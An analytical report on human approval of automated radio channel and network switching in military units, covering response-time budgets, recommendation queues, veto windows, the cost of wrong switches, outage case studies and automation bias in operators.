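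A channel change moves radios to another frequency in the same band after the current one goes bad. In simulation, two radios can do this in milliseconds, but the software first has to detect the problem, which takes between 1 and 1.5 seconds if it waits for three bad readings half a second apart. In *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026), Ashish Parikh, co-CEO of the radio maker Doodle Labs, argues that spectrum conditions can change in under a second, which makes it "impractical" to wait for an operator to diagnose the fault or retune. This is convincing for drones and other autonomous vehicles, the article's main subject, because a short loss of contact can disrupt them. It is less convincing for a unit that could miss 40 seconds of map updates without harm, because how long a unit can be out of contact matters more to an overseer than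 how fast the spectrum changes.

Changing band or network takes longer because every radio has to switch. In the example unit, software might take several seconds to move 40 radios from S-band to C-band. Soldiers working by hand would need minutes, or longer if they had to set up the second network from scratch.

Changes of plan, such as moving a headquarters from its primary means of communication to its alternate, are the slowest. Under the Modern War Institute's sample card, a division leaves its primary after two missed radio checks in a row, with a check every 15 minutes. The second missed check comes 15 to 30 minutes after the link fails, depending on the timing. Losing more than half of all packets for 10 minutes is another trigger, and staff move from the alternate to the contingency after 45 minutes without a satellite window. The card accompanies the Institute's *Prologue*, a fictional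 account of a US division defending the Polish-Lithuanian border region, so its numbers are one planner's idea of sensible limits. Real breaks can be far longer. An Army publication on DVIDS describes a corps that lost voice and data for four days at a desert exercise, with no backup, after one network component failed. People have plenty of time to decide on switches like these, and hours or days to decide on changes to the PACE plan itself.

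### The time budget

Between hops and changes of plan, the answer depends on arithmetic. The time budget is the number of seconds a person has to respond:

time budget = tolerable break − detection time − execution time

Suppose the example unit can go 30 seconds without its S-band network. The software takes 3 seconds to detect the jamming and recommend C-band, and moving the radios takes 7, which leaves the officer 20 seconds to approve the change. The officer takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to understand the situation, 7 to decide and 3 to act, for a total of 30. The unit is therefore out of contact for 40 seconds, which is 10 seconds too long. If it could go 120 seconds without the network, the officer would have 110 seconds, which is easily enough to approve the change.

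Halving both the detection and execution times would add only 5 seconds to the time budget. The length of break the unit can tolerate matters much more, and it depends on what the link is carrying. On the Modern War Institute's card, a delay of more than 60 seconds in the queue between allied artillery systems is reason to leave the primary, while the satellite link is allowed 45 minutes. A network that carries both calls for fire and routine reports has to meet the shorter limit. The example unit could avoid applying that limit to everything by letting the software send calls for fire over HF at once, as short texts, while the map and chat wait for the officer.

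Detection can take far longer than 3 seconds if the enemy is subtle. At Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division's exercise in spring 2026, the opposing force did better by degrading the division's network than by shutting it down. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*, soldiers who knew they were being jammed turned on their sensing equipment, while those who thought the network was working badly tried to repair it. Lt. Col. John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said the doubt kept them from "going all in" on a solution. If a unit can tolerate a disruption for 30 seconds but takes a minute to recognise it, time runs out before anyone can recommend anything. A degraded link still carries some traffic, though, so the unit may be able to tolerate it for longer than a complete break. The Army is developing algorithms for NGC2 that should tell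 users whether a system is down or an enemy is disrupting it.

The time allowed also has to cover the possibility that the first switch fails. If C-band is jammed too, the officer has to repeat the steps. Each attempt takes 40 seconds with approval and would take 10 seconds without the officer. A unit that can tolerate 120 seconds therefore has time for at most three attempts with approval. This supports McFarlane's complaint to Breaking Defense about step-by-step responses to jamming on several bands at once.

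### How long people take

The officer's 30 seconds is an invented figure, and the best measurements of the same steps come from driving. Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then sound an alarm for the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They defined takeover time as the time from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

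Working out what is going on takes longer than touching the brake, so an average of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that 20 seconds is plenty of time. To measure how long understanding takes, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and say how fast each was going relative to their own. People's answers on the number and positions of the cars became more accurate with longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A signal officer similarly has to see which radios have gone silent and where, and then whether the problem is spreading. But each clip had only four or six surrounding cars, and the example unit has 40 radios.

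The closest experiment on the decision itself is *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which 274 people watched video from a simulated delivery drone. When a sound alerted them to a problem, they watched for another 10 seconds and then had up to 7 seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, software greyed out unsafe actions and left four, two or one to choose from. People with one action left decided faster, but choosing between two took about as long as choosing among six. A shorter list of frequencies might therefore save an officer little time. The participants were not drone operators, nothing real was at stake, and the researchers set the 7-second limit, so the experiment doesn't show how long a good decision takes.

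| Step | Invented figure | Figure from experiments | Task in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 0.5 s | Drivers in a simulator looking up after an alarm |
| Understand | 15 s | 7 to 12 s for positions, 20 s or more for relative speeds | Viewers of motorway clips |
| Decide | 7 s | Up to 7 s allowed | Overseers of a simulated drone |
| Act | 3 s | About 1 s | Drivers moving their hands to the wheel after looking up |

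The figures from experiments add up to roughly 16 to 29 seconds, so with 20 seconds available, a quick operator might act in time but a slow one would not. The estimate is rough because it combines different people doing different tasks, and some of the steps probably overlap. None of those people was running a radio network. Air Force planning experiments are closer to the officer's work, but they are mainly useful for showing whether operators catch bad recommendations.

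Averages also hide the slowest responses. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times have a long tail, with a fair number of drivers needing much more time than average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of non-urgent takeovers that lasted between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Because of the long tail, Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. In the studies they compared, the suggested budgets were on average 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time. Part of that buffer gives the driver time to steer or brake, which the radio budget already counts as execution. The rest allows for slow responses, and a signal officer's budget needs the same allowance. Too much time can also cause problems, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

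*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when holding a device or doing a visual task, and an officer reading a tablet in a command post is doing both.

Things can also get worse after a person responds. Wang and Zhou analysed recordings of drivers supervising assisted-driving systems on real roads. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover on average. Similarly, after the officer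 agrees to a switch, a radio network stays down until the radios have switched over.

### When recommendations queue

So far the officer has been free whenever a recommendation arrived. If another one is already waiting, the delay is longer. For recommendations that arrive at random moments and take varying times to review, the average delay is:

average delay = s / (1 − ρ)

Here *s* is the average review time and ρ is the share of time that the operator is busy. The delay runs from a recommendation's arrival to the decision on it. On average, it equals *s* for the new recommendation plus *s* for each one already waiting or under review. The average number already there is the arrival rate times the average delay, and the arrival rate times *s* is ρ. The average delay is therefore *s* plus ρ times the average delay, which rearranges to *s*/(1 − ρ). This assumes that review times vary in a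 particular way, with many short ones and a few long ones.

With an average review of 30 seconds and a budget of 110, the formula gives these results:

| Recommendations per hour | Share of time busy | Average delay | Decisions that miss the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 40 s | 6% |
| 60 | 50% | 60 s | 16% |
| 90 | 75% | 120 s | 40% |

At 90 recommendations an hour, the officer is free a quarter of the time, yet the average decision comes too late. A few hard cases cause much of the delay. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the average delay would fall to 75 seconds. At 120 an hour, recommendations arrive as fast as the officer can review them, and the queue grows without limit.

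The officer's other work also adds to the delay. Suppose reports and radio calls take up half of the officer's time, also in jobs of about 30 seconds each, and the officer handles everything in order of arrival. Then 30 recommendations an hour produce the 120-second delay. If the officer instead interrupts other work for each recommendation, the delay falls back to about 40 seconds, plus the time needed to switch tasks.

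Jamming causes longer delays than the formula predicts, because one jammer affects many links at once and the recommendations arrive together rather than at random. Suppose a jammer silences ten vehicles on a forward slope and the software sends the officer a separate recommendation for each radio. If each review takes 30 seconds, the officer makes the first decision after 30 seconds and the last after 300, with an average delay of 165 seconds. The formula predicts an average of 33 seconds for ten recommendations an hour. Only the first three decisions fall within the 110-second budget. Each review will probably also take longer during an attack, when several things have gone wrong and the commander is asking why the map has frozen.

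Feeney quotes James Maxwell, a team lead at the C5ISR Center, as saying that reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. Even 500 reports would average only about one an hour over three weeks, which an officer could easily handle. The work becomes difficult when many arrive within the same few minutes. These reports were sent up the chain of command, so they are only a rough guide to how many recommendations software would have made.

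Better software could ask one question about all ten radios, which would remove most of that queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. Above that load, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. Slowing down would not help a unit that has already lost contact, but putting off minor recommendations or adding a second reviewer would. At 90 recommendations an hour, two people sharing the queue would cut the average delay from 120 seconds to about 35, if the unit had a second trained person to spare. The opposing force in the Mojave gets a similar benefit by letting each troop commander decide when to switch, so no single officer has a queue.

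*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents while they run, also treats requests for human review as a queue. It compares a person's response time with the period in which an action can still be reversed. For a radio switch, the queue delay should be compared with the time budget first, because the unit loses contact whether or not anyone can reverse the switch later.

### Why a veto window rarely helps

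With a veto, the software goes ahead unless the officer objects within a set window, and the unit is out of contact while that window is open. If the software acted at once, the example unit would be back in contact after 10 seconds, 3 to detect the jamming and 7 to move. A 10-second veto window doubles that to 20. The officer needs 5 seconds to notice the alert and 15 to understand the situation, so the radios would start to move before the officer had worked out what had happened. A window long enough for the officer to step in would last 30 seconds, and the unit would be out of contact for 40, the same as if the officer had to approve the move.

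A veto works only if its window is at least as long as the operator's response time and no longer than the time budget. Approval also requires the operator to respond within the budget, so whenever there is too little time for approval, there is too little for a veto. A veto's advantage is that it limits the damage when nobody answers. If the officer is wounded or asleep, a system that needs approval would leave the unit on the jammed band.

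Vetoes are even weaker when recommendations queue up. If ten 30-second veto windows open together and each review takes 30 seconds, the officer can review only one recommendation before the other nine go ahead. The log would contain ten switches and no objections, as if the officer had agreed to all of them. Gaube and colleagues warn of this kind of illusion, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

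Objecting also does not restore contact. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers think this was because rejecting could not resolve the situation. An officer who vetoes the move to C-band likewise leaves the unit on a jammed S-band. So the officer also needs time to find a better option, unless the software shows the next best one beside its recommendation.

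A veto window disrupts communications much less if it opens before the link fails. The software could announce the move to C-band when packet loss reaches 10% and switch at 20%, so that messages still get through while the officer decides. This works when a link gets worse gradually, for instance as vehicles drive out of range, but not when a powerful jammer switches on nearby and the link fails without warning.

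## What a wrong switch costs

A slow decision can be better than a fast one that is likely to be wrong, so anyone setting up oversight needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does. Switching software can switch when nothing was wrong, stay on a failed link, move to a worse or forbidden channel, move only part of the unit, or switch back and forth. Soldiers switching by hand make the same mistakes, and the best-documented examples come from networks that used no AI.

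### The five errors

If the software moves the example unit off a healthy S-band network, the direct harm is small. All 40 radios lose contact for the 7 seconds the move takes and have somewhat less range until they return. A larger headquarters can lose more. Under the Modern War Institute's sample plan, a division that needlessly leaves its chat rooms for the satellite link can no longer send graphics or written changes to orders.

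A needless switch also produces extra emissions, because radios must transmit to join the new network and confirm that they are on it. Bradley and Almanza, two officers of III Armored Corps, write in *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line* that static formations in Ukraine that gave off a lot of radio energy were vulnerable to Russian signals intelligence and precision fire. A few seconds of transmission add little to the signature of a command post that transmits all day, but they could give away a patrol that had been silent.

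Staying on a failed link delays whatever the link was carrying. If a position report arrives a minute late, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h has travelled 500 metres, so artillery fire aimed at its last reported position will probably miss. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 1.7 km in that time, so a warning may reach soldiers after the drone does.

Software usually detects a link that goes silent, but it can easily miss one that still responds with wrong data. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an example from a failure in Amazon's cloud computing business in October 2025. Engineers had designed the customer support site to bypass a system holding account details if that system failed to respond. During the failure, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. The equivalent in a radio network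 would be a link that passes every test message while delivering a map that is ten minutes old.

Moving to a worse channel prolongs the break in contact, as when an enemy is jamming all of S-band and the software picks another S-band frequency. A forbidden channel may work well for the unit while disrupting someone else. For example, C-band includes the frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz, which aircraft radio altimeters use to measure height above the ground. An emergency frequency is silent most of the time, so software that looks for a quiet channel would rate it highly. After a switch to a forbidden channel, the operator's screen would show 40 radios in contact and no lost messages. Another unit would complain later, if it could work out who was interfering.

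If only part of a unit switches, the rest is cut off from the network. Some soldiers miss the order, and others have radios that can't make the change. Bradley and Almanza point out that a corps may plan to use a satellite-capable radio as the fallback for its artillery network before its divisions have received that radio. Such mismatches are common because the Army equips units in phases. Soldiers who are cut off get no warnings, and they may give away their position by calling repeatedly on a frequency nobody else is using. The rest of the unit also stops receiving their location, which raises the risk of firing on them.

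Switching back and forth repeats all of these harms. If the example unit changed band once a minute, it would be out of contact for about 12% of the time, and every move could strand more radios. Repeated switching can also worsen the underlying problem, as it did at Amazon. AWS runs automatic health checks on the equipment that spreads incoming traffic across its servers. The software removes any machine that fails a check and restores it when it passes. In October 2025 the checking system brought new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so healthy machines failed one check and passed the next, and the software kept removing and restoring them. The extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic switch away from whole data-centre zones, which took working capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m.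 engineers turned off the automatic switching, which resolved the connection errors.

### How small error rates add up

An error can be rare for any one switch and still happen most days. If a share *p* of switches is wrong, the chance of at least one wrong switch among *n* is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented figures, that software makes 200 switches a day across a large formation and 0.5% of them are wrong. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error in a day is about 63%. Over five days, it is more than 99%.

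The same formula applies to the radios within a single switch. If each of the example unit's 40 radios receives the order with 99% reliability, there is a 33% chance that at least one is stranded. If the unit changes band five times a day, the chance of stranding at least one radio that day is 87%. The table shows how the chance for one switch depends on network size.

| Reliability for each radio | 10 radios | 40 radios | 100 radios |
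|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |

To keep the risk for 40 radios at 1%, each radio could miss only about one order in 4,000.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. On a battlefield they often aren't. Suppose the 40 radios travel in four groups of ten, and a ridge blocks the order for either a whole group or none of it. Each radio still receives 99% of orders, but the chance that a switch strands any radio falls from 33% to 4%. When one does, it strands at least ten radios together, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent.

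Repeating the order also works better when misses are independent. Sending it twice then raises each radio's reliability to 99.99% and cuts the chance of stranding one to 0.4%. Behind the ridge, the second order fails for the same reason as the first, so the chance stays at 4%.

Wrong switches can also come in batches, because a single software bug or faulty sensor may cause many of them. If they average one a day but come ten at a time, a batch occurs roughly every ten days. The formation then has about an even chance of going a week without a wrong switch, compared with about one in a thousand if wrong switches were independent. A week without one is therefore weak evidence that the software is sound. An enemy who learned what triggers a switch could also cause a batch on purpose.

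The risk of stranding radios affects how sure the software should be before it acts. Suppose the example unit can either switch now or wait a minute to be certain that the enemy is jamming it. One way to compare the two is to count radio-seconds, the number of radios out of contact multiplied by how long they are out. A move puts 40 radios out of contact for 7 seconds, which is 280 radio-seconds. It also strands 0.4 of a radio on average, which adds 240 if recovering a radio takes ten minutes. That makes 520 for the move and another 520 for the return to S-band, or 1,040 in total. Waiting adds no radio-seconds if the link is fine. If the enemy is jamming it, waiting adds 2,400 for the silent minute, plus 1,040 for the switch and return that follow. Switching now is better if the chance of jamming is above about 30%.

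If it took an hour to recover a stranded radio, that threshold would rise to 59%. The time needed to find stranded radios can therefore matter more than the time the move takes. The calculation treats every radio as equally important, although losing contact with the soldier who calls for artillery is usually much worse than losing contact with a supply truck. It also leaves out emissions.

### Three military failures

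AI caused none of the failures described here or in the civilian cases that follow. They are useful because they show how a fault spread and how long people took to fix it.

III Armored Corps lost voice and data for four days in the desert in the winter of 2024, when it went to the National Training Center to command the 1st Armored Division in a large exercise. The outage began when the corps tried to connect its network to the division's and a critical component at corps level failed. The corps used that connection to coordinate intelligence, artillery, movement and supplies. Bradley and Almanza attribute the collapse to a network failure in a controlled environment, with no jamming involved.

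Bradley and Almanza do not name the component or describe the repair. They blame the Army's habits more generally. Units treat the PACE plan as a formality, practise too little with HF and satellite links, and sometimes run every step of the plan through one network, so that a single fault disables them all. They also say that the Army is withdrawing the company technicians who used to help units on site. Bradley and Almanza are arguing for more training and technical support, so they have a reason to stress those causes. Software that switches between links would not have helped if every fallback depended on the failed component, because no working link would have been left.

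The 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq is a clear case of part of a force changing frequency while the rest stayed on the old one. On 14 April, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for tracking and directing all aircraft in the zone.

Aircraft entering the zone were supposed to change their radio frequency and the code their identification equipment sent in reply to an electronic query. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains that the fighters changed both, while the helicopters, which had entered about an hour earlier, changed neither. The helicopter crews did not know they had to, and the AWACS controller never told them. Controllers usually kept helicopters on the old frequency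 because most of their flights stayed near the border. After the accident, the operation's commander testified that staff had described this arrangement as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Even on the same frequency, the two crews could have talked only if the fighters had turned off their anti-jamming mode, and the fighter pilots' instructions didn't tell them to do that for Black Hawks.

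The fighters picked up the helicopters on radar and twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks had flown into the zone but did not tell the fighter pilots. The helicopters' symbol had disappeared from the AWACS display when mountains blocked their signals. Each fighter made a single pass, probably too fast and too far away for the pilot to see the markings, and the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the helicopter crews could not hear any of the fighters' conversation with the AWACS because the helicopters were on a different frequency. The crews therefore had no chance to correct the mistake.

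The wrong code's role is less clear. The president of the Air Force's investigation board concluded that it was why the fighters received no reply to one type of electronic query. GAO found that this was wrong. With the settings the fighter pilots said they had used, they should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters were sending, and nobody has established why they didn't. Army pilots told Time, in *So, Who's to Blame?*, that the Air Force had never given the helicopter crews the code for use inside Iraq. An Air Force official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, so a shared frequency alone might not have saved the helicopters.

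The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone, so lack of time was not the problem. The underlying fault also went uncorrected for months. According to pilots' testimony cited by Leveson and colleagues, helicopter crews complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown.

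Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide on the night of 24 July 2025. Ukrainian forces use thousands of its terminals for battlefield communications and some drone operations, partly because the service has resisted jamming. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Arab News, 2025) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, posted at 22:41 that Starlink was down "across the entire front", and later that it had recovered by about 01:05. Brovdi said that units flew combat missions without video during the outage. Another drone commander told Reuters that several operations had to be postponed.

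The outage began far from the front, while SpaceX was installing new software on the ground computers that run the network, according to a message to resellers reported by ISPreview (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *The cause of the global Starlink outage was technical work* reports that the update overloaded those computers, and essential services failed. Most users were back online within two and a half hours, though some had trouble until the next day. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), which measured the network from outside, found that connections returned in stages. That pattern fits control software restarting and working out stable routes again across thousands of moving satellites.

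Nobody at the front could have repaired this fault or avoided it by moving a dish or switching to a second Starlink terminal, because every terminal depended on the same ground software. Only a link that did not use Starlink could have helped, and Brovdi afterwards called for more varied means of communication. For a PACE plan, this means checking what each step depends on, including equipment and software that the unit never sees.

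### Two civilian failures of automated network change

Facebook and Amazon run fixed networks with large engineering staffs and no enemy trying to jam them, so the length of their outages is a poor guide to how long a battlefield repair would take. Their accounts are still useful because armed forces rarely publish this much detail about how a network change went wrong.

Facebook disappeared from the internet for nearly six hours on 4 October 2021. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, timed the failure from outside at roughly 15:40 to 21:28 UTC. Facebook (2021) traced it to routine maintenance on its backbone, the fibre network that joins its data centres. A command meant to assess available capacity instead disconnected the whole backbone, and a bug in Facebook's tool for auditing such commands kept the tool from stopping it. When the computing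 magazine Communications of the ACM asked for details of the tool, the company declined to add anything.

An automatic safeguard then turned the internal failure into a public one. Facebook's smaller sites hold its DNS servers, which convert names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. If one of these servers can't reach a data centre, it stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet, because its connection has probably failed. This is sensible when one site fails, since traffic goes to the others. This time every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so all the DNS servers stopped advertising their locations and the rest of the internet couldn't find them, even though they were still working.

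The example unit could make the same mistake if its radios switch to C-band on their own after 30 seconds of silence. A broken cable at the command post would then send the other 39 radios to C-band and leave the command post alone on S-band.

Repair was slow because the engineers' normal remote access ran over the failed connections, and their separate emergency access was down too. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools for investigating failures. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to get in and to change the equipment. They could not restore everything at once because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of demand could have disrupted the recovery. The company had practised for large failures and credited that practice with a smooth restart, but it had never rehearsed losing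 the whole backbone. During the outage, apps and people kept trying to connect, and Martinho and Strickx saw DNS servers around the world handling 30 times as many queries as usual.

Amazon's failure began on the evening of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services rely on. Nobody had given a wrong command. One program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for DynamoDB's internet addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails. AWS describes the following sequence.

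1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, began applying it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow Enactor did not repeat its check. It overwrote the newer plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan that was now in use, which left the address record empty.
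5. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Old orders could do similar damage in a radio network. If the signal officer sends the example unit to C-band and later brings it back, a delayed copy of the first order could send some radios to C-band again.

Engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the empty record as the cause and almost two hours more to restore it. Some of their tools depended on DynamoDB, so they had to get those working first. The failure also disrupted the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Amazon later turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the flaw.

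Problems continued after engineers restored the record at 2:25 in the morning. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to the whole fleet. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, which cleared the queue by 5:28. A backlog of network settings then slowed new servers for another five hours and set off the faulty health checks. Service did not fully recover until 2:20 in the afternoon, almost 12 hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

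If 40 radios rejoin a recovered link at once and all send their stored reports, the traffic may overload the link. Software that counts lost packets may then mistake the congestion for more jamming and switch again.

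## How well operators catch bad recommendations

An approval step protects a unit from a wrong radio or network change only if the operator recognises the mistake. Researchers have studied how well people catch errors with flight instruments, medical software and weapons. The results vary with how reliable the software is, how well operators know the task, and whether they can check the advice against anything else. None of these experiments used signal officers or radio networks, so the results are only a rough guide.

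### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead an operator to accept wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Suppose three radios of the example unit go silent behind a hill and the software wrongly recommends moving everyone to C-band. An officer who agrees without looking at the map has made an error of commission. If S-band is delivering a ten-minute-old map while the software reports a healthy link, an officer who doesn't notice has made an error of omission. Requiring approval doesn't help with the stale map, because the software has made no recommendation to approve.

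People accept wrong advice in several ways. Some skip some of the checks, some find a reading that contradicts the software and dismiss it, and some look at that reading without taking it in. A shorter checklist may help an officer who skips checks, but it does not help one who looks at the right reading and misses its meaning.

Operators become more complacent as software proves reliable. If software is right in 199 switches out of 200 and each review takes 30 seconds, the officer spends 100 minutes on reviews for every error, so checking less is a reasonable response. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors from complacency with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. More reliable software can still be the better choice. Suppose one system is wrong 50 times in 1,000 and the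 officer catches 80% of the errors, so ten get through. If a better system is wrong five times in 1,000 and the officer catches only 40%, three get through. But a commander would be mistaken to think that the officer provides the same protection with the better system, because the officer catches a smaller share of its errors.

*Automation*, an older laboratory experiment, shows how closely people can end up tracking the machine. Participants responded correctly 83.68% of the time without an aid and 88.67% of the time with one. The aid clearly helped, but people using it did hardly better than the aid alone, which was right in about 88% of cases.

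Operators who only watch a network also lose track of it, which makes bad recommendations harder to spot because they have no independent picture to check the software against. A signal officer who moves radios between channels by hand knows which channels were noisy this morning and which platoon was slow to answer last time. An officer who has approved the software's choices all week doesn't need to know this until the software fails, and then has to work it out with the network down. In experiments, people who had used the most highly automated aids had trouble going back to manual work.

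### Experiments with wrong advice

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, ran some of the best-known experiments on decision aids for time-critical military tasks. In one, a single operator managed four highly automated drones that had to destroy a set of targets in a limited time. Cummings compared four levels of decision support, at slow and fast rates of replanning. Operators did best on several measures with the highest level, which gave them a veto, but it also led to more cases of drones killing friendly forces by mistake. In her work on software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles, more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance, and a trial of a simple prototype showed a potential for automation bias.

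In the most relevant recent experiment, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

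In the easier rounds, where participants could check the shapes against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates include the trials where the advice was correct, about half the total. When the algorithm was wrong, the rates were roughly 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, skill and other differences. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in untimed practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but people who can't identify the aircraft have little basis for rejecting advice.

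Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials, but that figure probably overstates the problem. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about the total number of easy rounds with an algorithm's advice, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed trust, but the aid was wrong just as often under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label. A signal officer would probably respond to a vendor's label in the same way.

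Experts also accept wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time limits did not make this more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger because the experts gave more weight to the AI when short of time. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

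*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a much higher rate when it tested people on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. With one type of AI help, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. The West Point cadets did far better, probably because they could compare each aircraft with a guide and had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who has a map and separate readings from several radios is in a position like the cadets', while one who sees only the software's conclusion is closer to the position of the 2026 study's participants.

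Operators may also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that were writing code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. A signal officer who sees a test message arrive on C-band could just as easily assume that the map is correct.

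### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In late March and early April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the Patriot systems had identified the two planes as enemy missiles. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft, assumed it was Iraqi, and fired on a Patriot battery. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot units launched 11 times, so 18% of the launches brought down a friendly aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

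The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the lack of any way to combine the Patriot radar's data with that of other sensors, according to SpaceNews's report on the public summary. The crews therefore had little to check the system's answer against. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained for 12 years mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft and everything else in the air "have atrophied".

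The Army general in charge of air defence artillery worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. But a television reporter embedded with a battery, quoted in The Register (2004), said the computer created false targets and operators wondered whether what they saw was real. Operators can both trust and doubt a system if they cannot tell when it is wrong. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who led the effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system".

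*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and disputes explanations that centre on the crews or Army culture. This seems to be the right explanation for the wrong identification. Better training might have helped the crews reject it, but the system would still have produced it. The Army can't rely on a tired officer's approval to make up for a known software fault, whether the software controls missiles or radios.

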